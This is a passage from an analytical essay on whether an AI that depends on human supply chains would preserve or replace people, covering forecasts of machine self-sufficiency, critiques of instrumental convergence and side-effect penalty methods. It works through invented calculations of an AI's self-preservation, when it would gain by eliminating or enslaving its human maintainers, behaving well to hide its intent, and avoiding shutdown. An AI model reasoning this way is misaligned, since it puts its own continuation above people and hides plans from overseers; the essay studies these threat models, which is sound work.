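How far this protection extends depends on how the gain from seizing something compares with the risk. Suppose seizing a factory would raise everything the AI later achieves by 5 percent, but there is a chance *q* that the AI depends on the factory in some way it has overlooked and would be ruined. Seizing it is worthwhile on average if 1.05(1 − *q*) is more than 1, which means *q* is below about 4.8 percent. An AI reasoning this way would leave a chip factory alone, but it might see little risk in seizing the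 land of a remote farming village. Under Neyer's argument, people near the supply chain are therefore much better protected than everyone else.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is outside the world it acts on. They could represent its death by adding a rule that it loses all its useful actions when a certain region enters a certain state, but they consider such additions ad hoc.

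A real AI could have the same gap in its model of the world. Suppose it treats the power station that supplies it as just another region, containing scrap metal worth 10 units. It would dismantle the station for the metal and then stop working. It could not have learned of the danger from observation, because it made all its observations while the power was on. By contrast, a fisher who believes that the lake always refills will notice a smaller catch.

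Today's language models are trained on text explaining that computers need electricity, so an error this crude seems unlikely. In a comment on Neyer's essay, Aaro Salosensaari describes a subtler error. An AI might have learned how to copy itself to other data centres but not how the economy builds and supplies them. It could then fill every available machine with copies of itself and leave people less able to make more machines.

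### If everyone died at once

In 2022 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger replied that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone died tomorrow, nobody would repair the power grid. The processors used for AI last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. Much of the knowledge needed to run that supply chain exists only in the minds of engineers, who learned it on the job.

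Heninger argues that even if an AI could work out how to run these systems without people, it couldn't be confident of that until it tried, so killing everyone first would mean risking its future on untested skills. It could practise beforehand, but people would notice an AI running its own chip factory or power grid more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

One reader objected that Heninger lists the AI's problems without imagining how it would try to solve them. For example, an AI that could keep some power stations running might have several years to learn to make chips before its processors wore out.

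Heninger's argument also assumes that the AI has long-term goals, since an AI without them may be indifferent to its own survival. He points out that such an AI would also have less reason to seize control. But he doesn't rule out an AI that kills everyone and destroys itself in the process, either because it is indifferent to its survival or because it overestimates its skills.

### Slow replacement and forced labour

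In the comments on Neyer's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo accepted that it was a good argument against suddenly killing people, but not against gradually automating their work. Businesses replace workers with machines anyway when machines become cheaper. Each step of automation also leaves people with less say over the future, which helps an AI whose goals conflict with theirs.

Neyer replied that people would be hard to beat on cost. A human body runs on about 90 watts, repairs itself and is made of common materials. Donald Hobson, another commenter, answered that cost hardly matters if the AI plans far enough ahead. If its ideal future is a fleet of self-copying space probes, it can use robots that take ten times as long as people to do a job, as long as they are reliable enough to build something better.

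Hobson also found a tension between two of Neyer's claims. Neyer warns that it would be risky for an AI to copy itself, because two copies might each decide that the other was damaged and have no way to settle it. Yet he expects the same AI to rely on billions of people who don't share its goals. Hobson suggested that three copies could settle disputes by majority vote.

An AI that can't yet replace people could still treat them badly. Ngo observed that many rulers have met their need for cheap labour by enslaving people. Olson's stationary bandit protects his subjects' ability to produce, but takes as much from them as he can. An AI that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive and working, but it could do that while leaving them no freedom.

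Neyer agrees that forced labour is a real risk, but doubts that an AI could manage it without first bringing the world under a single government, because countries it didn't control could attack its hardware. Heninger likewise thinks it would be much harder to coerce or persuade everyone with the relevant skills than a small, chosen group, because people with those skills are spread across the world. Both arguments become weaker as an AI needs fewer people.

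### Keep or replace?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI relies on people to maintain its hardware. Each year there is a 1 percent chance that this arrangement permanently fails, perhaps because of a war, and the AI stops running. Its expected lifespan is then 1/0.01, or 100 years. If the AI instead tries to replace people with machines, there is a 50 percent chance that the attempt fails and destroys it. If the attempt succeeds, the yearly risk falls to 0.1 percent and the expected lifespan rises to 1,000 years. Averaged over both outcomes, the AI's expected lifespan if it makes the attempt is 500 years.

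Which option is better depends on the AI's horizon.

| Years the AI counts | Expected years if it keeps people | Expected years if it replaces them now |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39 | 24 |
| 185 | 84 | 84 |
| 500 | 99 | 197 |
| No limit | 100 | 500 |

The AI does better to keep people if its horizon is shorter than about 185 years, and to accept an even chance of immediate destruction if its horizon is longer. Even with no limit on its horizon, the AI should keep people if it discounts the future at more than 0.8 percent a year.

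Patience favoured conserving the lake because it could produce fish for ever, but here it favours replacement, because with a 1 percent risk each year the existing arrangement will almost certainly fail eventually. As with the investor who sells slow-growing whales, patience is a reason to preserve what one depends on only when there is no better way to stay supplied.

The table assumes that the AI must decide today. Suppose instead that research cuts the chance of failure by a tenth each year, from 50 percent to 45, then to 40.5, and so on. Each year of waiting carries a 1 percent risk of losing the people the AI depends on, but at first this risk is small compared with the benefit of a safer attempt. With no discounting, the AI does best to wait 18 years, by which time the chance of failure is 7.5 percent. It can then expect to last about 788 years in total, rather than 500 if it acted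 today. During those 18 years it would have good reason to look after the people who maintain it, so they could infer little from its good behaviour about what it would do afterwards.

An AI can also reduce its risk by building the replacement while people still run the old system. If the attempt fails, the AI still has its original 100 expected years, so a single attempt yields an expected 550 years rather than 500. This is another reason to expect gradual replacement rather than sudden destruction, although people would have more time to notice it.

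People might still be useful as a backup even after machines had successfully replaced them. Techno-Science's *Is AI dependent on humanity for its survival?* points out that a machine civilisation would be circular, since the robots maintaining its chip factories would themselves need chips. A severe solar storm could disable all the machines at once while leaving people unharmed. The article cites estimates that a storm like the one in 1859 has a 3 to 10.3 percent chance of occurring in any decade. Over 300 years, the chance of at least one is between 60 and 96 percent, though a storm of that size would not necessarily destroy every machine.

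Suppose people could restart the machines after any failure, unless a separate disaster had struck the people in the same year. If the yearly risk is 0.1 percent for the machines and 1 percent for the people, the AI's yearly risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. But people might also choose to shut the AI down. If the chance of this is more than about 0.1 percent a year, the AI is safer without them. Its best plan therefore depends on whether it sees people mainly as a backup or as a threat. An AI that could control people completely might keep them as a backup without risking a shutdown.

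### When could machines manage alone?

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. This would require robots to mine quartz, make and power chips, and repair everything involved, including one another. In January 2026, Cotra wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

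Cotra later debated the forecast with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026). Lee gave it a less than 10 percent chance of happening within 20 years, a median of 50 years, and a 10 to 20 percent chance of never happening. They disagree mainly about robots. Cotra thinks software limits today's humanoid robots more than their bodies do, in which case progress in AI would soon make them useful. Lee thinks their hands are much worse than human ones and that they break down too often. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than building a machine that can do everything.

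They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and only the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on this work by then, because it is profitable, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

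Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. Few of them work in data centres, since a large AI data centre employs between 15 and 300 people, according to an analysis cited in Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs*. Most must therefore work further up the supply chain. Cotra wants someone to track the total over time, because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI might be able to take over by coercing a small group or finding willing helpers. Lee doubts that the total will fall that far before robots can do everything, because people with the necessary skills have to be present at mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces all over the world.

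Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If demand surged at the end of 2027 because robots had become able to do most manual work, they think production clearly could reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The main limits are the time needed to build factories and the supply of precision gears for the joints.

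How many workers these robots could replace depends on how long each robot lasts. Factories making 3 million robots a year would eventually sustain a total of 15 million if each lasted five years, but only 3 million if each lasted one year. With a one-year life, even 10 million a year would sustain only 10 million robots, too few to replace tens of millions of people one for one. Denain and Rivière assume that people still run the factories, and they leave out robots that build other robots, which could speed up production considerably.

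Forecasts about AI research are easy to confuse with forecasts about self-sufficiency. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Clark gives a better than 60 percent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. That system would still need people to make its chips and generate its electricity. Neyer wrote in 2022 that it was very hard to get a robot to re-seat optical cables reliably in a data centre. In October 2026 Information Age reported that Meta was testing robots that plug in network cables and press the power buttons on servers. This is progress on the task Neyer described, but a test doesn't show that the robots are reliable, and the task is a tiny part of the work people do to keep AI systems running.

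AI is also unlikely to become self-sufficient all at once. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI systems will direct human workers first, then robots in fully automated factories, and eventually microscopic machines. In another post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three milestones for any sector of the economy. At "adequacy", machines can just about keep producing something without people. At "parity", losing the machines would slow progress more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", output would rise if people left. No major sector has reached adequacy, since output would still fall to zero without people. An AI that got rid of people at adequacy might survive but would lose most of its output, so it would still have a reason to keep them, though that reason would be gone by supremacy.

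### Would an AI want that much power?

The argument so far has assumed that an AI would seek resources on a scale that threatens people. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that things such as power would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that many intelligent agents would pursue them. The third is that these agents would do so far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad would find more money useful for many purposes but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The prediction of catastrophe depends on the third claim, and he argues that the leading arguments don't establish it.

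In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's terms, the question is whether an AI would care about people more than about what it could gain by harming them. Thorstad thinks language models absorb a good deal of moral understanding from their training. He told GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its reply shows that it could recognise what was wrong with the plan, but a conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do with real power.

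Thorstad also criticises a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They shuffle an agent's rewards among the possible outcomes and show that, under most arrangements, the agent does better by keeping its options open, which means avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to enter Dreamland, so designers could remove the danger by offering it. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see Dreamland as much like being switched off, then the number of options a choice leaves open is a poor guide to what agents will do.

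Gallow grants Bostrom more but still doubts the conclusion. He assumes that an AI's desires are picked at random, then asks what it is likely to choose. Besides the bias towards preserving its desires, he finds only two others, towards acts that leave less to chance and towards acts that allow more choices later. Neither clearly favours eliminating people, since people might fight back unpredictably and a world without them might offer fewer choices.

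A bias towards more choices is also different from a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines an AI that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of its possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so an AI with random desires will probably play.

A commenter on Gallow's draft objected that he was wrong to compare complete plans. Gallow proves that an AI with random desires is equally likely to prefer either of any two such plans. But suppose there are ten outcomes, nine of which the AI can reach only by first improving its technology. If each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, the AI will begin by improving its technology 90 percent of the time, even though it is equally likely to prefer either of any two outcomes. Gallow's bias towards more choices already covers this example,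 but the commenter argued that the same thing would happen if better technology gave the AI the same number of choices and made each one more powerful.

These doubts also count against the hopeful arguments. Neyer and Heninger expect an AI to protect people because it needs them to survive, which assumes that most AIs would try to survive. If instrumental convergence is too weak to show that an AI would take over the world, it may also be too weak to show that an AI would maintain its power supply. In that case, more depends on what developers train each system to value.

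### What machines need from their surroundings

Proponents of another argument, substrate-needs convergence, predict that self-sustaining machines would displace people whatever the machines' goals. The machines must keep replacing parts that wear out. Any design whose side effects make it easier to produce more of the same will become more common, whether or not anyone intended those effects. Hardware can also work at temperatures and pressures that people could not survive. Proponents argue that over many generations of parts, the machines would change the Earth to suit their own production until people could no longer live there. Proponents consider this outcome inevitable, and one estimate is that it would happen less than 500 years after machines become self-sustaining.

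The mechanism resembles that of the bacteria that acidified their surroundings. The bacteria killed themselves, but these machines' own supplies would grow more secure while they ruined what people depend on.

The mechanism is plausible, but it's much harder to show that the outcome is inevitable. An AI that could run an industrial economy could presumably also monitor the air and the climate. Proponents answer that it could correct only the effects it detected, so the undetected ones would accumulate. Some harm would probably go undetected, but an effect large enough to make the Earth uninhabitable would be hard to miss. The AI would also need a reason to correct that effect, and once it no longer depended on people, it might have one only if it valued them for their own sake.

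## What would a time-extended account of instrumental rationality need to include?

The strongest objection to the idea of time-extended rationality is that ordinary decision theory already covers it. An agent that maximises expected utility, has a correct model of the world and looks far enough ahead has already counted everything it depends on. If it still ruins something, ruining it was the best choice, and there is no mistake for a new theory to correct. For example, the AI that weighed up replacing its human maintainers used ordinary decision theory to work out when people were worth keeping, by comparing expected lifespans.

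In the lake example, the agent can do this counting by backward induction, which means solving a plan from its last step. In the last round, with *h* fish in the lake, the fisher does best to take them all, so the lake is worth *h*. One round earlier, if the lake holds at least 50 fish, the fisher does best to leave 50, which become 100, so the lake is worth *h* + 50. Each earlier round adds another 50. The fisher needs no separate rule to protect the lake, because the calculation already includes the future catch from fish left in the water.

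### What the calculation needs

Backward induction starts from a value for the final state. It also needs a description of the world that includes everything later results depend on, and probabilities for what each act will lead to, including other people's replies. The agent must be able to rank all the outcomes, still rank them the same way when the later choices arrive, and do the calculations.

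Real agents often lack one or more of these. The cod assessors had the wrong estimate of the stock, the builders of Biosphere 2 had not accounted for the concrete, and the present-biased lake owner's preferences change when the lake opens. The calculation alone can also be too large to carry out. Ten dependencies that can each be at any of 100 levels have 10²⁰ possible combinations. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, tried to calculate exactly what an agent could still achieve from each position in small grid puzzles, and the method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins.

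A defender of the standard theory can say that these are failings of agents, not of the theory, just as people's mistakes in addition don't refute arithmetic. This seems right for most of the list, so most of what a time-extended account adds will be advice about models.

In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) discusses a closely related claim, which he calls the intelligence-completeness thesis. According to this thesis, a clever enough agent will look far ahead and avoid permanent losses because they would hinder any goal it has. Chang replies that intelligence and final goals are independent, so a brilliant system could pursue a terrible goal. That is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a system whose only goal is to make paperclips still has excellent reasons to look after its factories if its model is correct. Chang also observes that flattery and unsafe tool use have persisted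 as language models improved. This is more relevant, because it is a reason not to assume that a more capable system will have a correct model.

Tenenbaum objects to the standard theory itself. He describes daydreaming on the subway when he could have graded a paper or found a slightly better seat. By the standard theory, he risks falling short of ideal rationality each time he misses such an improvement, yet he was going to work and did that perfectly well. He also argues that a theory of means should not dictate what people care about. If it allows someone to prefer the destruction of a university to scratching a finger, it should allow someone to want a good cake without having decided how good. Some decision theorists allow for gaps or imprecision in preferences, but Tenenbaum thinks this doesn't go far enough because their theories still start from momentary preferences.

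### Six requirements

The following list is a new synthesis, not one author's theory. A time-extended account should ask an agent to:

- represent each dependency as a quantity that the agent's own acts can change
- put a value on what is left when the planning period ends
- treat losses it can't undo, and losses it hasn't identified, separately from ordinary costs
- model how other people and systems will respond
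- judge whole plans as well as single steps
- count the cost and the risk of any substitute

Representing dependencies as quantities changes only the agent's model, but a longer planning horizon can't make up for leaving one out. *Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) describes a company that assigns employees time slots at the water cooler to cut waiting. Its formula includes waiting times but not the conversations through which employees share ideas and build trust. Suppose the slots save $500 a day, and lost cooperation costs $2 on the first day, $4 on the second and so on. The daily cost exceeds the saving after 250 working days, and the company is worse off in total after 499. A planner whose formula omits cooperation would approve the slots however long the horizon was.

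Assigning a value to the stock left at the end of a plan can correct the agent's model or change the agent's values. Suppose a fisher plans 12 rounds at a time but will fish for 24. The first plan empties the lake in round 12, so the fisher catches 650 fish and then none. A single plan for all 24 rounds yields 1,250. The fisher loses 600 fish because the first plan ignores the later rounds, and valuing the stock at the end of round 12 corrects that mistake. But if the fisher is leaving for good after round 12 and strangers will take over, valuing the stock means caring about the strangers, which a theory of instrumental rationality can't require.

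Whether a loss is permanent depends on the agent. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines side effects partly by whether the agent alone can freely and instantly reverse a change within agreed limits of time and cost. If a lake takes 30 years to clear, the loss is temporary for a government but probably permanent for a hotel on its shore. An agent that records such limits, and knows what it might learn by waiting, can handle irreversible losses within the standard theory.

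Losses nobody has identified are harder to account for, and here the requirement does amend the theory of rationality. An agent could assign a probability to "something I have missed", but it would have no grounds for choosing 1 percent over 10. It can still leave more room for error when it acts on a new scale, can't undo its actions, or would see the damage only late. A defender of the theory could call this a rule of thumb for choosing the missing probability, but the theory doesn't supply that rule.

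Keeping such losses separate also affects how an agent weighs them. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) compares ways of stopping an AI from harming someone for the sake of its own reward. A fixed penalty works only if the AI's other rewards have an upper limit and the penalty is large enough, whereas a veto works however large those rewards become. On the lake, a penalty of 1,000 fish for destroying the stock won't stop an agent that would gain 1,001 fish by doing so.

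Modelling other people's responses requires a large change to the agent's model, because the way the world develops then depends on the agent's own policy. Trivedi and colleagues give the examples of job applicants who rewrite their CVs for screening software and pilots who lose some of their flying skill by relying on autopilot. AI developers can change a policy within days, while organisations may take months to respond and laws may take years. A system that detects no reaction may therefore wrongly conclude that none is coming.

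A requirement to judge whole plans would change the theory of rationality. It is the most disputed item, because Hedden and others hold that every requirement applies at a single time. The argument for it rests on cases where people have imprecise ends. The furniture maker who wants to save money and keep a good sawmill can defend each of his 102 price cuts, so without this requirement nothing he did counts as a mistake.

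Counting the cost and risk of substitutes is again a matter of the model. If keeping a dependency is worth *V*, a working substitute is worth *W*, switching costs *c*, and the switch succeeds with probability *p* but otherwise leaves nothing, the agent gains on average by switching only if

*pW* − *c* > *V*.

A new lake would be worth 600 fish if it worked out, and the old one is worth 500. Moving uses up 50 fish and means losing the old lake either way, so the move is better on average only if the new lake has more than about a 92 percent chance of working out.

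### The whale owner, the self-torturer and the AI

Three cases show which requirements make a difference.

| Requirement | Whale owner | Self-torturer | AI replacing its suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies as quantities | Already met | Already met | Matters if the AI took people's skills as fixed |
| Value of what is left | Saves the whales if the owner values them alive | Stops him if he can price pain exactly | Saves people if the AI values them for their own sake |
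| Permanent and unidentified losses | Can delay the sale | No change | Favours trials and delay |
| Others' responses | Matter if buyers pay less | No change | Can make replacement too risky |
| Whole plans | No change | Tell him to stop somewhere | No change if its goal is precise |
| Cost and risk of substitutes | Matter if the investment may fail | No change | Protect people over short horizons |

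If a whale population grows 5 percent a year and investments return 8 percent, the sustainable catch from a hundred whales is worth only as much as 64 whales sold today, so Clark's owner sells them all. But if selling them all at once cut the average price by more than 36 percent, the owner would do better to keep the population and sell only the sustainable catch. The owner should also hesitate if the investment has more than about a 2.8 percent chance each year of becoming worthless, because its average return would then be below 5 percent.

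The permanence of extinction can matter too. Suppose the owner will learn next year whether tourism makes the herd worth 150 alive. If it doesn't, the owner can sell the whales then, when there will be 105 of them. Selling now and investing the money yields 108 by next year, so waiting is better if the chance that tourism raises the herd's value to 150 is above 1 in 15. Apart from these corrections, the list still permits extinction. An owner with a safe investment, steady prices and nothing to learn makes no mistake about means by selling, and the whales would be saved only if the owner's values changed.

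The self-torturer already has all the facts and no rivals, so a better model wouldn't help him. If he could put an exact money value on pain, he could use backward induction to work out where to stop. Since he can't, only the requirement to judge whole plans rules out going to the highest setting, and it still permits a good deal of pain.

The AI's attempt to replace people with machines had a 50 percent chance of destroying the AI. If it wrongly assumed that the attempt would succeed, it would expect to run for 49 of the next 50 years after replacing people, compared with 39 if it kept them. Including the chance of failure reduces the 49 years to 24, so the AI should keep the people. Over 500 years, replacing them still gives a longer expected running time, 197 years compared with 99. A 50 percent chance that people would notice the plan and shut the AI down permanently would cancel that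 advantage.

An AI's concern about needs it has overlooked would affect when it replaces people, more than whether it does. If its horizon is unlimited and it doesn't discount the future, even a gamble with an 11 percent chance of success is better than 100 expected years with people. A sufficiently patient AI that didn't value the people who maintain it could meet all six requirements and still get rid of them.

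### Penalties for lost options

Some AI researchers have tried to build the protection of later options directly into an agent's reward. They start from the problem that a designer can say what a robot should do but can't list everything it should leave alone. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, add that the designer may have specified the wrong goal and will want to correct it later. A factory robot that has already broken the equipment can't pursue the corrected goal.

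The method of attainable utility preservation gives an agent a set of auxiliary goals. For each possible act, the agent compares how well it could achieve each auxiliary goal after the act with how well it could after doing nothing. It adds up the sizes of the differences, divides by the total it could achieve after doing nothing, multiplies by a caution setting λ, and subtracts the result from the act's reward. Suppose two auxiliary goals are each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and an act would cut one to 4 and raise the other to 12. The differences add up to 8 out of 20, so with λ at 0.67 the act's reward falls by about 0.27.

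In small grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough for an agent to avoid damage it had not been told to avoid, which suggests that acts that ruin one goal often ruin many. When λ, which sets the agent's level of caution, was above 1, the agent was too cautious to ever complete its task, because finishing ended the episode and made every other goal unreachable. One version also disabled its off-switch, because it looked only one step ahead and the shutdown came later.

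The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues include gains because an agent that avoids shutdown becomes better able to achieve almost anything, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage this. In the lake example, however, an agent that restocks the fish would be penalized much as it would be for overfishing.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use a simpler measure, based on how much an act reduces the agent's ability to reach each possible state of the world. One version ignores how long reaching a state would take. On the lake, that version gives no penalty for catching 90 of 100 fish, since the stock can recover, but a heavy one for catching 96. If reachability is instead discounted by 1 percent a round, catching 90 makes a full lake only about 3 percent less reachable. The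 measure therefore protects thresholds well but penalizes the erosion that comes before them almost not at all.

An agent's behaviour also depends on what it compares its results with. In one test, a sushi dish moves along a belt towards a hungry person. An agent that tries to preserve the starting state takes the dish away, because eating is irreversible. In another, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. If it compares the result with a world in which it never acted, it may put the vase back on the belt to be smashed. A shared lake raises both problems. If the agent compares its results with the lake as it found it, stopping other people from fishing counts as a success, but if it compares them with what rivals would have done anyway, it may face no penalty for emptying the lake.

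The 2020 method comes closest to putting a value on what is left at the end. It assumes that an unknown second task will follow the current one, and gives the agent extra reward according to how quickly it could do each possible task from where it stops. Reaching each possible end state counts equally as a task. This still favours leaving fish in the lake, because the agent could remove them later but couldn't bring them back once they had died out. To discourage interference, the method gives no credit for tasks that would have become impossible if the agent had done nothing.

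Krakovna and colleagues found that rewarding reversibility alone failed when the job required an irreversible act. The agent lost that reward whatever it did, so it pushed boxes into corners to save time. The exact future-task method avoided both damage and interference in the puzzles where they could run it. A neural-network approximation caused about one side effect per run in the three-box puzzle, compared with three with no extra reward.

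These methods differ in how they treat substitutes. A measure based on whether particular states can still be reached counts a ruined lake as a loss even if an identical one is nearby, whereas attainable utility counts no loss if the auxiliary goals are about eating and the second lake can supply the food. All of these methods measure what the agent could later do, so they protect a community that fishes the same lake only to the extent that its options overlap with the agent's.

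Balogh grades acts by what they leave for the person affected. In one example, an AI holds poisoned water and has two steps left to help someone who is thirsty. Continuing its own task harms nobody immediately, so it scores 1 for immediate effects. But it leaves too little time to help safely, so it scores 0.2 when future effects are included. Swapping the water scores 1 on both measures. When Balogh removed the look-ahead to future effects, the AI sometimes caused harm it could have avoided. The main world has only 27 kinds of situation, and the guarantee assumes that the AI correctly predicts what follows each act, an assumption also made in the standard theory.

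Choosing how cautious to be is difficult in practice. Overman and Bayati (2026) note in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that the original attainable-utility method offers no principled way to set the caution parameter λ and no guarantee about how often harm will occur.

### Frameworks for long-run optimisation

Nokhiz and colleagues offer a procedure for people designing an optimisation. The designers start from the original formula, identify everyone it affects and what those people want, and find out what went wrong. They then quantify the harm, consider how it might feed back through the wider system, and decide at which of four layers to correct for it: physical resources, rules and taxes, monitoring, or long-term strategy. Nokhiz and colleagues assign the lost conversations at the water cooler to monitoring, for example, and bias in hiring software to rules.

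Nokhiz and colleagues illustrate short-term thinking with a company that pushes quarterly sales through aggressive discounts, from which customers learn to stockpile and wait for the next offer. They propose adding λ*W* to the sales target, where *W* combines the company's and customers' welfare and subtracts harm to others, and λ is the weight given to *W*. Suppose a campaign raises sales by 100 and lowers *W* by 60. With λ at 1 the net change is +40, so the campaign passes, but with λ at 2 it is −20, so the campaign fails. They accept that such weights depend on context and that their scheme doesn't settle conflicts of value.

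The scheme is most useful for finding missing dependencies and tracing how people respond. It is weaker on rivalry and on damage done in small steps, because the three causes it examines are ignorance, error and short-term interest. It also relies on feedback, giving a harm more weight as it appears. That would work for a sales campaign but not for the shallow lake, which can look healthy for a century after farmers have overloaded it.

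Chang proposes that an AI settle three things before it acts: how far ahead to count consequences, whose interests to count, and which losses nobody can undo. The AI may not silently set any of them to zero. One of his examples is a coding agent that tidies a project by deleting its tests, and so removes its way of finding its own mistakes. Chang also wants the assessments kept separate, because a single score would let a gain in one hide a loss in another.

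This framework requires more than instrumental rationality does. An AI following it would question the whale owner's plan even when the investment is safe and the price holds, because the AI must also judge whether the goal deserves pursuit. Chang leaves the formulas and tests to later work, so the framework doesn't yet specify how long a horizon is long enough or when a substitute is good enough to justify giving up what it replaces. It may also handle the self-torturer case badly. If the AI applied the three checks to one turn of the dial at a time, it might approve all thousand turns, because the harm each one adds is imperceptible.
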